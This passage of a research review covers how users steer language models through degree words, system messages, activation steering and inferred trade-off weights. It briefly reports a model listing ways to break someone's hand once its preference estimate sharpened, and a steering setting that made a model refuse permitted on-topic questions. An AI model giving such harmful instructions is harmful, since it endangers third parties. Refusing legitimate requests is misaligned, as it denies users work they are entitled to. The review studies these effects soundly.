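| Blunt about both | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Gentle about both | 1 | 9 | 6 |
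| Blunt about the argument, gentle about the spelling | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Gentle about the argument, blunt about the spelling | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The student wants the third response and would dislike the fourth. Both have the same scores, so neither weights nor target scores can separate them. A developer could split frankness into two objectives, one for arguments and one for spelling, but that would help with few other requests. In words, a user can ask for a quality in just one part of an answer, or make it conditional, as in "keep it short unless the stain might become permanent".

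### A change that words state poorly

Words work less well when a preference is about how much of something the user wants. In *ColorRef*, Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues (2026) measured this with colours, where the size of a change is easy to calculate. They gave a language model a colour's coordinates and an instruction such as "make it somewhat more red", and the model returned new coordinates. They used CIELAB, a coordinate system designed so that distances roughly match the differences people see.

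Qwen3-14B's median shift towards red was 1.1 units for "a little", 6.8 for "somewhat" and 76.3 for "much". If a user wants a shift of 24 units, "somewhat" falls 17.2 units short and "much" overshoots by 52.3. A word's effect also depended on the direction, with "much" changing lightness by only about 30 units.

The researchers then tested 128 other starting colours with targets 6, 12 or 24 units away. One set of instructions gave only a direction. Another used a fixed rule: "a little" for small corrections, "somewhat" for those between 9 and 18 units, and "much" for larger ones. A third used the phrase that had come closest to the required step in earlier measurements of the same model. The table shows the average distance from the target after one change.

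| Instruction | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 4 12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction only | 11.91 | 8.36 |
| Degree word from the fixed rule | 12.36 | 11.06 |
| Degree word from measured steps | 6.86 | 5.89 |

Under the fixed rule, adding a degree word did not help Qwen and made Gemma worse. Qwen still moved in the requested direction about 99% of the time, so its errors were mainly in how far it moved. Choosing the degree word from measured steps helped mainly with the largest corrections, where it often meant replacing "much" with "somewhat". When instructions gave exact coordinate changes, outputs nearly always reached the target.

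### Whether "slightly" means less than "somewhat"

In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested ten degree words on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Each prompt told the model that architects should spend, for example, "slightly more" or "drastically more" time on innovation, and the model had to set the share of their working time to spend on it. Tabach tested each word 30 times at each of two levels of randomness.

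At the lower level, the ten words produced only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, "moderately" gave 45%, and "drastically" and "dramatically" gave 70%. This part of the test is a little unfair, because the prompt did not give the current share, and "slightly more" has no definite value without it.

When Tabach did state the current share, the words' effects largely matched their order of strength at low starting values. From 0%, the stronger words produced shares about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones. From 75%, all ten words led to 80%. A smaller range makes sense near the ceiling, but it doesn't explain why, from 89%, "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no change in any run, while "drastically" usually raised the share to about 91%. A user who wanted a big increase would have had to guess which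 synonym worked.

The study covers only one model and one task. It did not test people for comparison, and they may also fail to distinguish some of these words. But in the rewriting experiment by Chang and colleagues, models also misjudged the amount of change in prose.

The model in Tabach's test followed exact numbers perfectly, and the models in the colour test did so almost perfectly. But in both tests the output was itself a number, so the model could copy the requested number or do a simple sum. A request for "30% humour" is harder because humour has no unit the model can count, so methods such as MAESTRO have to train the model to connect stated percentages with behaviour.

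An earlier study, *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024), compared prompting with representation engineering, a form of activation steering, as ways to set five attributes of a text to several intensities. GPT-4 judged the results. Prompting did about as well or slightly better, and larger models did not necessarily allow smoother control of intensity.

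### Training models to follow written preferences

Most chat models accept a system message, which is text placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave. The training data for open models used to have little variety in these messages, often just "You are a helpful assistant". In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model called Janus on 196,956 different system messages.

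The training data for Janus covers four broad dimensions of preference: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. These contain 107 specific handwritten values, such as giving several solutions to a problem. For each of about 66,000 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo generated three new combinations of values, turned each into a system message, and wrote a response that followed it. Janus was therefore trained on three responses to each instruction, each written for a different imagined user.

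The test of Janus on new preferences used three new system messages for each of 315 instructions from existing benchmarks, of which 921 messages remained after people checked them. Human judges compared pairs of responses using a scoring guide written for each case. Counting ties in which both responses were good, Janus won or tied 75.2% of comparisons with Mistral's own chat model, 72.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% with GPT-4. The paper's introduction gives a 57.9% win rate for the GPT-4 comparison and names a different version of GPT-4, so the size of Janus's lead over GPT-4 is unclear.

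Lee, Park and colleagues also trained versions with different parts of the data. GPT-4 Turbo scored these from 1 to 5 on how well they met the stated preferences:

| System messages in training | Responses in training | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 |
| Standard | Generally helpful | 3.87 |
| None | Written for varied preferences | 4.01 |
| Varied | Written for varied preferences | 4.17 |

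The varied responses account for nearly half of the improvement, even when the model never saw the preferences behind them. Janus's score also fell only slightly when the researchers removed the system messages at test time. A model can't follow preferences it hasn't been given, so much of the score must reflect general quality. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training responses, so it may also have favoured Janus. Janus's three answers to an instruction overlapped less in wording than those of Mistral's chat model or GPT-4 Turbo, but that doesn't show that each answer suited its user. A stronger test would also score each answer against the other two users' preferences and check that it scores lower.

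Later work uses real people's preferences and measures steerability more directly. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) builds a dataset from the often contradictory preferences of public figures and trains a single model with each person's inferred preferences placed before the question. In 2026, Sorensen and colleagues introduced Spectrum Tuning, which changes post-training so that models respond better to perspectives given in the prompt. They also found that released chat models were less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks.

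### What one-sided training takes away

A written preference works only if the model can still produce the behaviour it describes. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training a model towards one view removes its ability to adopt another. They distinguish a narrow default, where the model expresses one view unless told otherwise, from a loss of steerability, where it also fails to express another view when asked.

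One study used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that represent opposite ends of a cultural dimension. For example, one question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one end of one dimension at a time, which gave 12 versions of each model. A held-out question counted as steerable only if the model was asked for each end in turn and chose the matching answer both times.

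All three models showed the same pattern. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1. Another model scored the free-text answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully expresses the view in question.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions that were steerable | 88% | 0.9% |
| Questions on which the model recognised which answer fitted each view | 76% | 11% |
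| Free text without instructions, agreement with the trained view | 4.00 | 6.09 |
| Free text when asked for the opposite view, agreement with that view | 6.28 | 5.12 |

The fall from 88% to 0.9% exaggerates the loss for someone who asks for a written answer. At one late checkpoint, the model chose the trained view on almost every multiple-choice question, regardless of the instruction. It could still argue for the opposite view in its own words, though less strongly than before.

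Steerability also depended on how strongly training penalized drift from the original model. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, more than 80% of questions stayed steerable with the strongest penalty, and fewer than 25% with the weakest. In a separate test on survey questions that divide American political groups, steerability in Llama 3.1 fell only from 46% to 31%.

The researchers then trained the Llama models further to identify which answer fits which view. Steerability returned to 95%, while the models still chose the trained view by default on 90% of questions. The identification prompts resembled the steering prompts, which may explain part of this recovery. Even so, the result suggests that a developer can keep a firm default without giving up steerability.

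These models were trained on unusually one-sided data, so the figures are not estimates of how much steerability a commercial assistant has lost. They are still a reason to train on varied preferences, as in Janus and the jointly trained policies, instead of adding a control after the model has learned a single view.

### A description with a number attached

A user can also describe a quality in words and set its strength with a number. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with activation steering in *Persona Dosing*. They freeze the language model and train a small network to change the model's activations. A written description of a quality, such as humour or sycophancy, determines the kind of change, and a strength parameter determines its size.

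Users can't tell what a given strength will do, because the same value has different effects on different traits. The researchers therefore measured the average trait score, on a scale from 0 to 100, at several strengths on ten questions. They fitted a rising curve to the results and used it to look up the strength for each requested score. For sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 on ten other questions.

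Across seven traits, the average error was 4.7 to 6.2 points, depending on the model. These figures exclude requests outside the range of the fitted curve, which made up 6 of 28 for Llama 3.1, 8 for Qwen3 and 14 for Gemma 3. The requested score is an average over many responses, so a request for 60 may produce some mild answers and some extreme ones. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), which studies graded requests for human values such as religious ones, reports that the expressed intensity responds asymmetrically to the requested intensity.

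Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, instead attach a number to the whole system message. At each step, their method computes the next-token probabilities under the user's message, p, and under a standard message, q, and makes the final probability proportional to

p^(1+α) / q^α

With α = 0, the model generates text as usual. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50% under the user's message, but 80% and 20% under the standard one. The second token's probability rises to 80% with α = 1 and 94% with α = 2.

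The tests used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One checked whether the model followed exact instructions, such as length limits, and in another it was told to answer only questions in one field.

| α | Exact instructions followed | Off-topic questions refused | On-topic questions accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 71.8% | 17.9% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 60.6% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 76.7% | 80.7% | 43.9% |

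The paper's text describes acceptance of on-topic questions as stable or rising, but its results table shows a fall for all five models. A higher α therefore made the models refuse more often in general, not just follow their instructions more closely. A similar problem appeared when the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 played weak and strong students. At α = 2, its accuracy in mathematics as a weak student fell from 91% to 11%, as intended, but its accuracy as a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%.

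### Controls in commercial products

Commercial assistants mostly combine free text with a few coarse settings. ChatGPT's custom instructions, for example, let users write preferences that apply to later conversations. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI also gave developers a verbosity setting with low, medium and high levels and a reasoning effort setting, which affects how long the model works on a problem before answering. According to OpenAI's announcement for developers, an explicit request in the prompt, such as one for a five-paragraph essay, overrides the verbosity level.

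These levels are closer to target scores than to trade-off weights. A developer can ask for a short answer but can't state how much completeness to give up for it.

OpenAI has said little about how it trains models to follow such settings. According to its model card for gpt-oss, two models with public parameters from the same month, it trained them to support three reasoning levels, and a line of text in the system message, such as "Reasoning: low", selects one. The card does not describe the rewards or data used to train this behavior, so outsiders can't tell whether the training resembled any of the multi-objective methods above.

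### Translating words into weights

A product could also let people describe their preferences in a sentence and have a language model turn it into trade-off weights, as Promptable Behaviors does for simulated robots. Users then don't need to understand the scale of the weights, and the policy still receives exact numbers.

The translation can go wrong even when the policy follows its weights perfectly. In the wine example, the best answer changes from the one-liner to the five short steps at a helpfulness weight of 40%. Suppose a user writes, "I'm at a party, but I'd really like to save this shirt," and a weight of 45% would suit them. If the translator outputs 65%, the user still gets the five steps, but if it outputs 35%, they get the one-liner. The right weights also depend on how the rewards are scaled, so the translator has to account for that.

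Some preferences can't be converted from words into numbers. "Blunt about my argument, but gentle about my spelling" would probably become equal weights on frankness and kindness, which don't specify which part of the essay should get which treatment. Conversion could also erase the differences between degree words, as when four of Tabach's words produced the same number.

A developer could keep the user's original sentence in the prompt alongside the weights, so that the model can still use its details. But the model might then apply the same preference twice. If a user asks for "something fairly short", the model could receive both that request and a high brevity weight, and give an answer that is far too short.

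## Inferring a user's trade-off weights

People have to know what they want before they can describe their preferences in words or numbers. Luo and colleagues' MATO changes the weights during generation, but it starts from weights that the user supplies. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone planning a drive. If this person could say that scenery counts for 3, traffic for 2 and road surface for 1, a program could find the best route for those weights. Most people find it easier to say which of two routes they prefer, and a program can work out the weights from such choices.

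### Why stated weights are unreliable

Decision analysts have studied stated weights since at least the 1970s. They often rescale each attribute so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1, so each weight has to reflect how much the options differ on that attribute. Suppose the answers to a question range from 50 to 500 words, and a user gives detail and brevity equal weight. If the answers instead range from 50 to 100 words, a ninth of the original spread, the weight on brevity should fall to 10%.

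People adjust their weights to an attribute's range much less than they should. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested two methods and found too little adjustment with both, though a regression procedure did better than asking people for ratios. According to *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* (2009), every study in the literature found the same problem. On an index where 1 is the ideal adjustment, people often scored well below 0.30.

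Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggest, more charitably, that people have a plausible range in mind and ignore artificial changes to the options. For example, someone who says brevity matters may be thinking of chatbot answers in general. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than the others.

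The weights a person gives depend on how the question is asked. To give swing weights, a person imagines an option that is worst on every attribute, says which attribute they would improve first, and compares the other improvements with that one. To give trade-off weights, they judge how much of one attribute makes up for a loss in another. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that both kinds of weight respond more to the range of an attribute's values than directly stated ratios do. However, Fischer also found that trade-off judgments put more weight on the most important attribute than the other methods did.

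### What a choice reveals

Suppose a user prefers an answer that scores 5 on detail and 6 on brevity to one that scores 8 and 2. If w is the weight on detail and the user judges by the weighted sum, then

5w + 6(1 − w) > 8w + 2(1 − w)

so w is below 4/7, or about 57%. If the same user prefers (7, 4) to (5, 5), w is above 1/3. Two choices have narrowed the weight to between 33% and 57%, and the user never had to name a number.

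People don't always choose consistently. To allow for this, a program can apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the weighted totals and add a factor b for the user's reliability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · Σ wᵢ(rᵢ(y₁) − rᵢ(y₂))))

At b = 0 the user chooses at random, and when b is very large the user almost always picks the response with the higher weighted total.

A program can start by treating all weights as equally likely. After each choice, it multiplies the probability of every possible w by the chance that a user with that w would have chosen the same way, then rescales the results to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule. With b = 1 and only five possible weights, the two choices above give:

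| Weight on detail | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any choice | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After the first choice | 34% | 31% | 22% | 10% | 3% |
| After both choices | 23% | 29% | 27% | 15% | 5% |

The most probable weight is now 30%, even though 50% fits both choices, because 30% fits the first choice very well and only narrowly contradicts the second. This conclusion is sensible if the user often makes mistakes, but misleading if they rarely do.

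### Comparisons that reveal nothing

If two answers differ only in detail, every user who values detail will prefer the more detailed one, so the choice gives no information about how a user weighs detail against other qualities. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) shows that the standard update still changes the estimate of the user's weights after such a choice.

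In the counterexample, the user's true weight on the first objective is 10%, and the user never makes a mistake. Of every 20 pairs the user compares, 19 differ by one point on the first objective and not at all on the second, and only the remaining pair is informative. With b = 1, the formula gives the user's choice in each of the 19 a probability of 52% if the weight is 10% and 73% if it is 100%, so each of these choices pushes the estimate up. The estimate settles at 100%, and asking more questions does not correct it. This happens because b = 1 underestimates the user's reliability, which a developer can't know in advance.

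Oh and colleagues' method, AMPLe, replaces the curve with a step. It multiplies the probability of every weight that agrees with the choice by 1 − γ, and that of every other weight by γ, a number between 0 and 0.5. An uninformative choice multiplies every probability by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change. Because γ is above zero, one mistaken answer doesn't permanently rule out the true weights. In the example with five weights, γ = 0.2 gives the 50% weight a probability of 50% and each of the others 12.5%.

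In the counterexample, AMPLe correctly narrows the weight to below 20%, then picks a value in that range at random. The paper gives the remaining expected error as zero, but a random pick would be off by five percentage points on average.

### Choosing the next comparison

AMPLe also chooses which pair to show. From a pool of up to 1,000 pairs, it picks the one for which the user is closest to equally likely to choose either option, under its current estimate of the weights. If w lies between 1/3 and 4/7, a good next question is (8, 3) against (2, 8), because the preferred option changes at a w of about 0.45, near the middle of that range. Either choice makes about half of the range unlikely. With two objectives and perfect answers, ten such questions would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

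Oh and colleagues tested this on simulated users who chose according to the formula above. The table gives the share of preferences that the estimated weights predicted wrongly, for summaries scored on three objectives. About 23% of the simulated answers contradicted the user's own weights.

| Update and choice of pairs | After 10 comparisons | After 20 | After 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard update, random pairs | 14.1% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
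| Standard update, active choice | 24.3% | 25.7% | 6.4% |
| Modified update, random pairs | 21.8% | 11.6% | 8.3% |
| AMPLe (modified update, active choice) | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2.8% |

Either change alone did worse than the plain method after ten comparisons, and only the combination helped from the start. With perfectly reliable users, AMPLe's error was 0.4% after 20 comparisons. With four objectives, its estimates converged within 20 comparisons for reliable users and 40 for noisy ones.

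These conditions were favourable because all the pairs were responses to the same prompt, and the researchers chose true weights that many pairs could help to estimate. AMPLe also did best in tests with other weights. Estimates were worse when the prompt changed from one comparison to the next.

The rule for choosing pairs also doesn't account for how hard a question is. The preferred response switches at the same weight for the pair (5.3, 5) and (4.7, 5.5) as for the pair (8, 3) and (2, 8), so AMPLe ranks the two pairs as equally useful. But a user with equal weights and b = 5 would answer the second pair correctly 92% of the time and the first only 56% of the time, because its two responses are almost alike.

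A more accurate estimate can also lead to a more harmful answer. In one of Oh and colleagues' examples, the prompt was a request for the best way to break someone's hand. After five comparisons, the model urged the user to seek help. After ten, the estimate was much closer to the simulated user's weights, and the model listed several methods. Developers therefore still need to set a minimum level of caution when weights are inferred.

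### How many comparisons are enough

Shao and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needs to grow only in proportion to k · log(k/ε), where k is the number of objectives and ε is the smallest difference in weighted value that the user notices. In their setting, the user compares whole policies and may answer that two are indistinguishable. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The user compares the policies that are best on each single objective, and the favourite becomes the benchmark.
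2. The algorithm adds other policies whose average scores it can't obtain by combining those of the policies it already has.
3. For each added policy, it looks for the probability p at which the user finds the policy indistinguishable from one that follows the benchmark with probability p and otherwise does nothing. (If the added policy is the better one, it mixes that policy with doing nothing instead.)
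4. Each match gives an equation, and solving the equations gives the weights.

For example, suppose the benchmark averages (8, 2), another policy averages (2, 6), and doing nothing scores zero on both objectives. A user with equal weights values the two policies at 5 and 4. A search that halves the range each time would offer the benchmark with probabilities of 50%, 75%, 87.5% and then 81.25%, and would stop there if the user can't notice differences below 0.1. The two options are exactly equal in value at 80%, where 0.8 · (8w₁ + 2w₂) = 2w₁ + 6w₂, which holds only if the weights are equal.

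Ten times the precision requires only three or four more questions per objective. But ε describes the user's perception, so a developer can't improve accuracy by asking more questions. The guarantee on the final policy also improves slowly, because the policy's possible loss shrinks with the cube root of ε.

The method needs a do-nothing policy that scores zero on every objective, which is hard to define for a language model. Shao and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could decline to answer, but silence is perfectly brief and usually harmless, so it probably wouldn't score zero on brevity or harmlessness. Comparing policies also takes effort. For k objectives, they propose describing each policy by at most k + 1 examples with probabilities, such as a drive that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise. With three objectives, a user might have to read four answers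 for each policy. The result gives good reason to expect that the number of questions stays manageable as objectives are added, but few people would go through this procedure to get an answer about a wine stain.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and instructions

Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of inferring a user's weights in *Promptable Behaviors*. They trained one policy for a simulated household robot that searches for objects, with five objectives, including speed, exploration and safety. A user in a hurry wants speed, but one whose child has just fallen asleep wants the robot to avoid bumping into things.

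In the first method, the user steers the robot once, and a program finds the weights under which the policy would most probably have taken the same actions. In the second, the user compares either two recorded paths or two groups of them. All the paths in a group come from the same weights, which makes the difference between the groups easier to see. In the third, the user writes an instruction and ChatGPT turns it into weights.

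Hwang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the inferred weights and weights chosen by experts, where 1 means the two sets have the same proportions. In a second test, with a chance accuracy of 50%, they showed people a situation and two paths, one produced for that situation and one for another, and asked which path suited the situation better.

| What the user provides | Similarity to the experts' weights | Correct path preferred |
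| --- | --- | --- |
| One demonstration | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| 50 comparisons of single paths | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.862 | 58.8% |
| One instruction, with ChatGPT reasoning step by step | 0.614 | 60.0% |

The similarity scores make the inferred weights look more accurate than they are, because even equal weights score well above zero. Each test situation prioritised one or two of the five objectives. Equal weights on all five would score 0.45 against a user who cares about only one, and 0.63 against a user who cares equally about two. ChatGPT's weights may therefore be no closer to the user's than equal weights would be, and the weights inferred from 50 comparisons of single paths were further off than equal weights. With 500 comparisons, the similarity rose to 0.897.

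Group comparisons were clearly the best method on both measures. Instructions came second in the test with people, despite scoring low on similarity, and require only one sentence from the user. The ChatGPT result is from 2023, and a current model would probably translate instructions better. For a chatbot, a demonstration would be an answer written by the user, and most users are trying to avoid writing one.

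### Choosing a response without learning the weights

A user who wants one good answer may not need accurate weights. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban et al., 2025) presents UserAlign, which uses the user's comparisons to select from a pool of 20 to 40 responses to one prompt. In most of the paper's tests, UserAlign represents each text with 64 numbers from a general-purpose language tool instead of scores on named objectives.

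UserAlign tracks all the preferences that fit the user's choices so far. It shows the user the response that currently looks best and the one that could beat it by the most under any of those preferences. It stops when no response could be better by more than a small margin. In the earlier example, if every answer in the pool is either (5, 6) or (8, 2), one comparison is enough, even though it leaves every weight below 57% possible.

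UserAlign needs few questions partly because it assumes that every choice is correct. A mistaken choice therefore permanently rules out the user's true preferences, whereas in AMPLe it does not. If no preferences fit all the choices, UserAlign stops and keeps only its current best estimate. Pădurean and colleagues report good results with simulated and real users. However, the user has to answer new questions for each new prompt, which is reasonable for a holiday plan or a picture but not for a quick factual question.

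A system can also show the user several good trade-offs at once. In *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions*, Chen, Dullerud and colleagues (2026) ask the user for a desired target and a strict limit on each objective. They then explore the part of the front that respects them and select a few options. They choose the set so that, whatever the user's weights, its best option is nearly as good as the best on the whole front. In tests that included engineering design and language models, five options captured over 99% of the available value. The wine question needs only three, and a user could pick one faster than they could answer a series of comparisons.

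### Predicting weights from the prompt

The Preference Orchestrator of Liu and colleagues asks the user nothing. A small network reads the prompt and outputs trade-off weights, so a technical question might get a high weight on accuracy and a request for a story a high weight on creativity. To train it, Liu and colleagues take the preferred response from each comparison in an existing dataset, score it with every reward model, and use as targets

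wₖ = exp(rₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. They reason that a response which people preferred must strike a good balance for its prompt.

But the formula ignores the rejected response. Suppose the preferred response scores 3 on harmlessness and 2 on helpfulness, and the rejected one scores 3 and 0. The annotator evidently chose the more helpful response, but with τ = 1 the formula puts 73% of the weight on harmlessness. The two responses differ only in helpfulness, so the trade-off can't be inferred from this choice. Adding a constant to all of one reward model's scores also shifts the targets, even though it doesn't change anyone's preferences.

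Even so, adapting the weights to the prompt improved average quality. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the Qwen model won 63.5% of comparisons, against 44.2% for a version trained with equal weights on every prompt.

This is evidence about a typical user, because the network gets no information about who is asking. It gives the same weights to the person at the party and the person doing the laundry if they word the wine question identically. The paper's theory also assumes that each prompt has one correct set of weights. The paper claims that the loss from predicted weights approaches zero with enough data, but its theorem gives only a lower bound on that loss, and the loss need not shrink when the bound does.

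Predicted weights make more sense as a default for users who state no preference, which is one of the uses Liu and colleagues propose. A developer could also use them as the prior in a Bayesian update, and then use the first few comparisons only to learn how the user differs from a typical one.

### Changing preferences and misread answers

Both AMPLe and *Promptable Behaviors* assume that a user's weights stay the same. Suppose a user puts 80% of the weight on detail for medical questions and 20% for recipes, and answers an equal number of similar comparisons about each. If the preferred response in a comparison changes at some weight between 20% and 80%, the user's medical answers would imply a weight above that point and their recipe answers a weight below it. However many questions it asked, AMPLe would assign equal probability to every weight between 20% and 80% and pick one at random.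 Learning separate weights for each subject would solve this, but the user would have to answer more comparisons. Oh and colleagues list context-dependent preferences as future work.

Inference also assumes that the reward models' scores match the user's own judgment of an answer. In the first example, the user rejected an answer that scored 8 on detail and 2 on brevity. If half of that answer was repetition, the user may have found it no more detailed than the other one and would have rejected it whatever their weights. The program still infers a weight on detail below 57%, even if the user's true weight is 80%. Allowing for random mistakes gives little protection if the reward model overrates repetition every time, because more comparisons then only narrow the estimate around the wrong weights. Users may also choose for a reason that none of the objectives measure, such as tone.

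Range effects in stated weights could also occur in choices. If people judge a difference relative to the other answers they just saw, a small difference in length will seem larger when all the answers are short, and the inferred weight on brevity will be too high. The experiments in decision analysis mostly asked people for weights or judgments about trade-offs, so they don't show how strong this effect is when somebody compares two texts. A developer could check by inferring each user's weights twice, from pairs that differ a lot and from pairs that differ a little. If reward scores are on a fixed scale and there is no range effect, the two sets of weights should agree.

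## Do a few dimensions capture what users want?

Inferring a user's weights only helps if weights on a fixed list of qualities can describe that user's preferences in the first place. A steerable policy with k objectives treats the value of response y to prompt x, for user u, as

value = w₁(u) · r₁(x,y) + … + wₖ(u) · rₖ(x,y)

Anyone who claims that this formula captures what people want is relying on four premises:

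1. Nothing matters to the user except the k qualities on the list.
2. The value of a response is a weighted sum of its scores on them.
3. The weights depend on the user and stay the same from prompt to prompt.
4. The scores depend on the prompt and the response, so a quality means the same thing to every user.

The lemma behind rewarded soups, for example, assumes a weighted sum. A control can still be useful if the premises are only roughly true, so it matters how inaccurate each one is.

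### A short list for each person or for everybody

People choosing between complicated options often consider only a few attributes. In *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people options from three databases and asked which attributes they had considered. The databases described cars by 57 attributes, houses by 33 and basketball players by 104. More than 80% of participants named at most five. For cars, 12 of the 30 named exactly three. The paper also cites a study by Schaupp and Bélanger in which the five most important attributes accounted for 84.2% of the total importance.

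This is good evidence that each person uses a short list, but the lists may differ. If 30 people each consider three attributes of a car, the group could depend on anywhere from three attributes to all 57. Liao and colleagues' system therefore keeps every attribute in the database and uses comparisons to find the few that matter to each user. A policy trained on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour can be adjusted only on those three, even if a user cares about others.

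Text also differs from cars because it has no ready list of attributes. Participants only had to pick from the attributes in a car database, whereas a reader may sense that something is wrong with a letter of condolence without being able to name the missing quality. A buyer can also apply the same three attributes to every car, while the qualities that matter in a letter hardly matter in code.

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for a small set of preferences behind people's choices between chatbot answers. They had GPT-4o infer the reasons for 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models. This produced 4,469 different reasons, which they grouped into categories. The 21 categories that each appeared in at least 1% of the data covered over 89% of the reasons.

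The abstract describes this as 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals. But the figure is a percentage of labels, and the researchers did not track individual users. Broad categories also make high coverage easy, since "clarity" alone contains 474 of the reasons. In a check, 50 people guessed why somebody else had preferred an answer and picked "other reasons" only 8.35% of the time. Even so, 21 categories is about twice the number of objectives in the largest experiments on steerable policies.

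### Learning the dimensions from choices

A better test of the first premise uses choices by many people, with a record of who made each one. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from recommender systems, which predict a person's taste in films from other people's ratings. A frozen reward model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. A learned matrix turns the embedding into a few scores, and each user has trade-off weights on those scores. Training adjusts the matrix and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a new user, training keeps the matrix fixed and adjusts only that user's weights.

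The LoRe paper tests its method on PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. It reports that the method predicted 71.0% of choices correctly, compared with 62.5% for one shared reward model. The method appeared to do just as well for people outside the training data, given an average of fewer than four choices from each person.

These figures are unreliable. The released code stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, so rejected responses reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could therefore tell the two apart by their punctuation alone. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found the error in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, and LoRe's developers told them that it had affected the published accuracies. Correcting it reduced accuracy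 in their replication from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. The published figure was 71.0%, well below the 98% the replication reached with the error, so it is unclear how much of the published figure the error explains.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula but also allows negative weights. The method needs several people's opinions on the same pair of responses. PRISM doesn't include these, so the researchers had language models imitate users and supply 50 judgments per prompt. With 40 choices per user, going beyond six dimensions improved results only a little further.

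The six dimensions may describe how a language model imitates people more than how people differ. For a second dataset, Shenfeld and colleagues wrote seven pairs of opposite traits, such as wanting long or short answers, and gave each simulated user two traits. The method then found dimensions that resembled these traits. This shows that the method works when preferences have a simple structure, which the researchers had built into this dataset.

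### Separating shared from individual preferences

The method of Eldagla and colleagues, reward basis decomposition, splits each user's weights into two parts:

r(x,y) for user u = e(x,y) · V(w̄ + δᵤ)

Here e(x,y) is the embedding, V is the matrix of learned dimensions, w̄ contains the weights shared by all users, and δᵤ is user u's deviation from them. Setting every δᵤ to zero gives all users the same reward function, and the resulting loss of accuracy measures how much the individual weights contributed.

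These weights can be negative, so a single dimension can represent both people who like jokes and people who dislike them. Ordinary trade-off weights are non-negative, so representing both groups takes two dimensions. In a test with simulated users, one dimension with signed weights predicted 89.0% of choices and two dimensions with non-negative weights predicted 88.8%. The number of dimensions a study finds therefore depends partly on whether it allows negative weights.

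The researchers applied the method to PRISM and to 200 users from Community Alignment, a dataset with participants from five countries. These 200 users had a median of 225 comparisons. On Community Alignment, the method predicted 67.0% of new choices, three percentage points more than the original reward model. Removing the individual parts changed accuracy by 0.07 points, well within the noise. Using 20 dimensions instead of one didn't help, nor did looking only at users with at least 200 comparisons. LoRe predicted about 61% of new choices on the same data but 99.5% of the choices it had trained on, so it had mostly memorised them.

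Learning from a new user's choices did not help either:

| Choices used to adapt to the new user | Shared reward only | Shared reward plus individual adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

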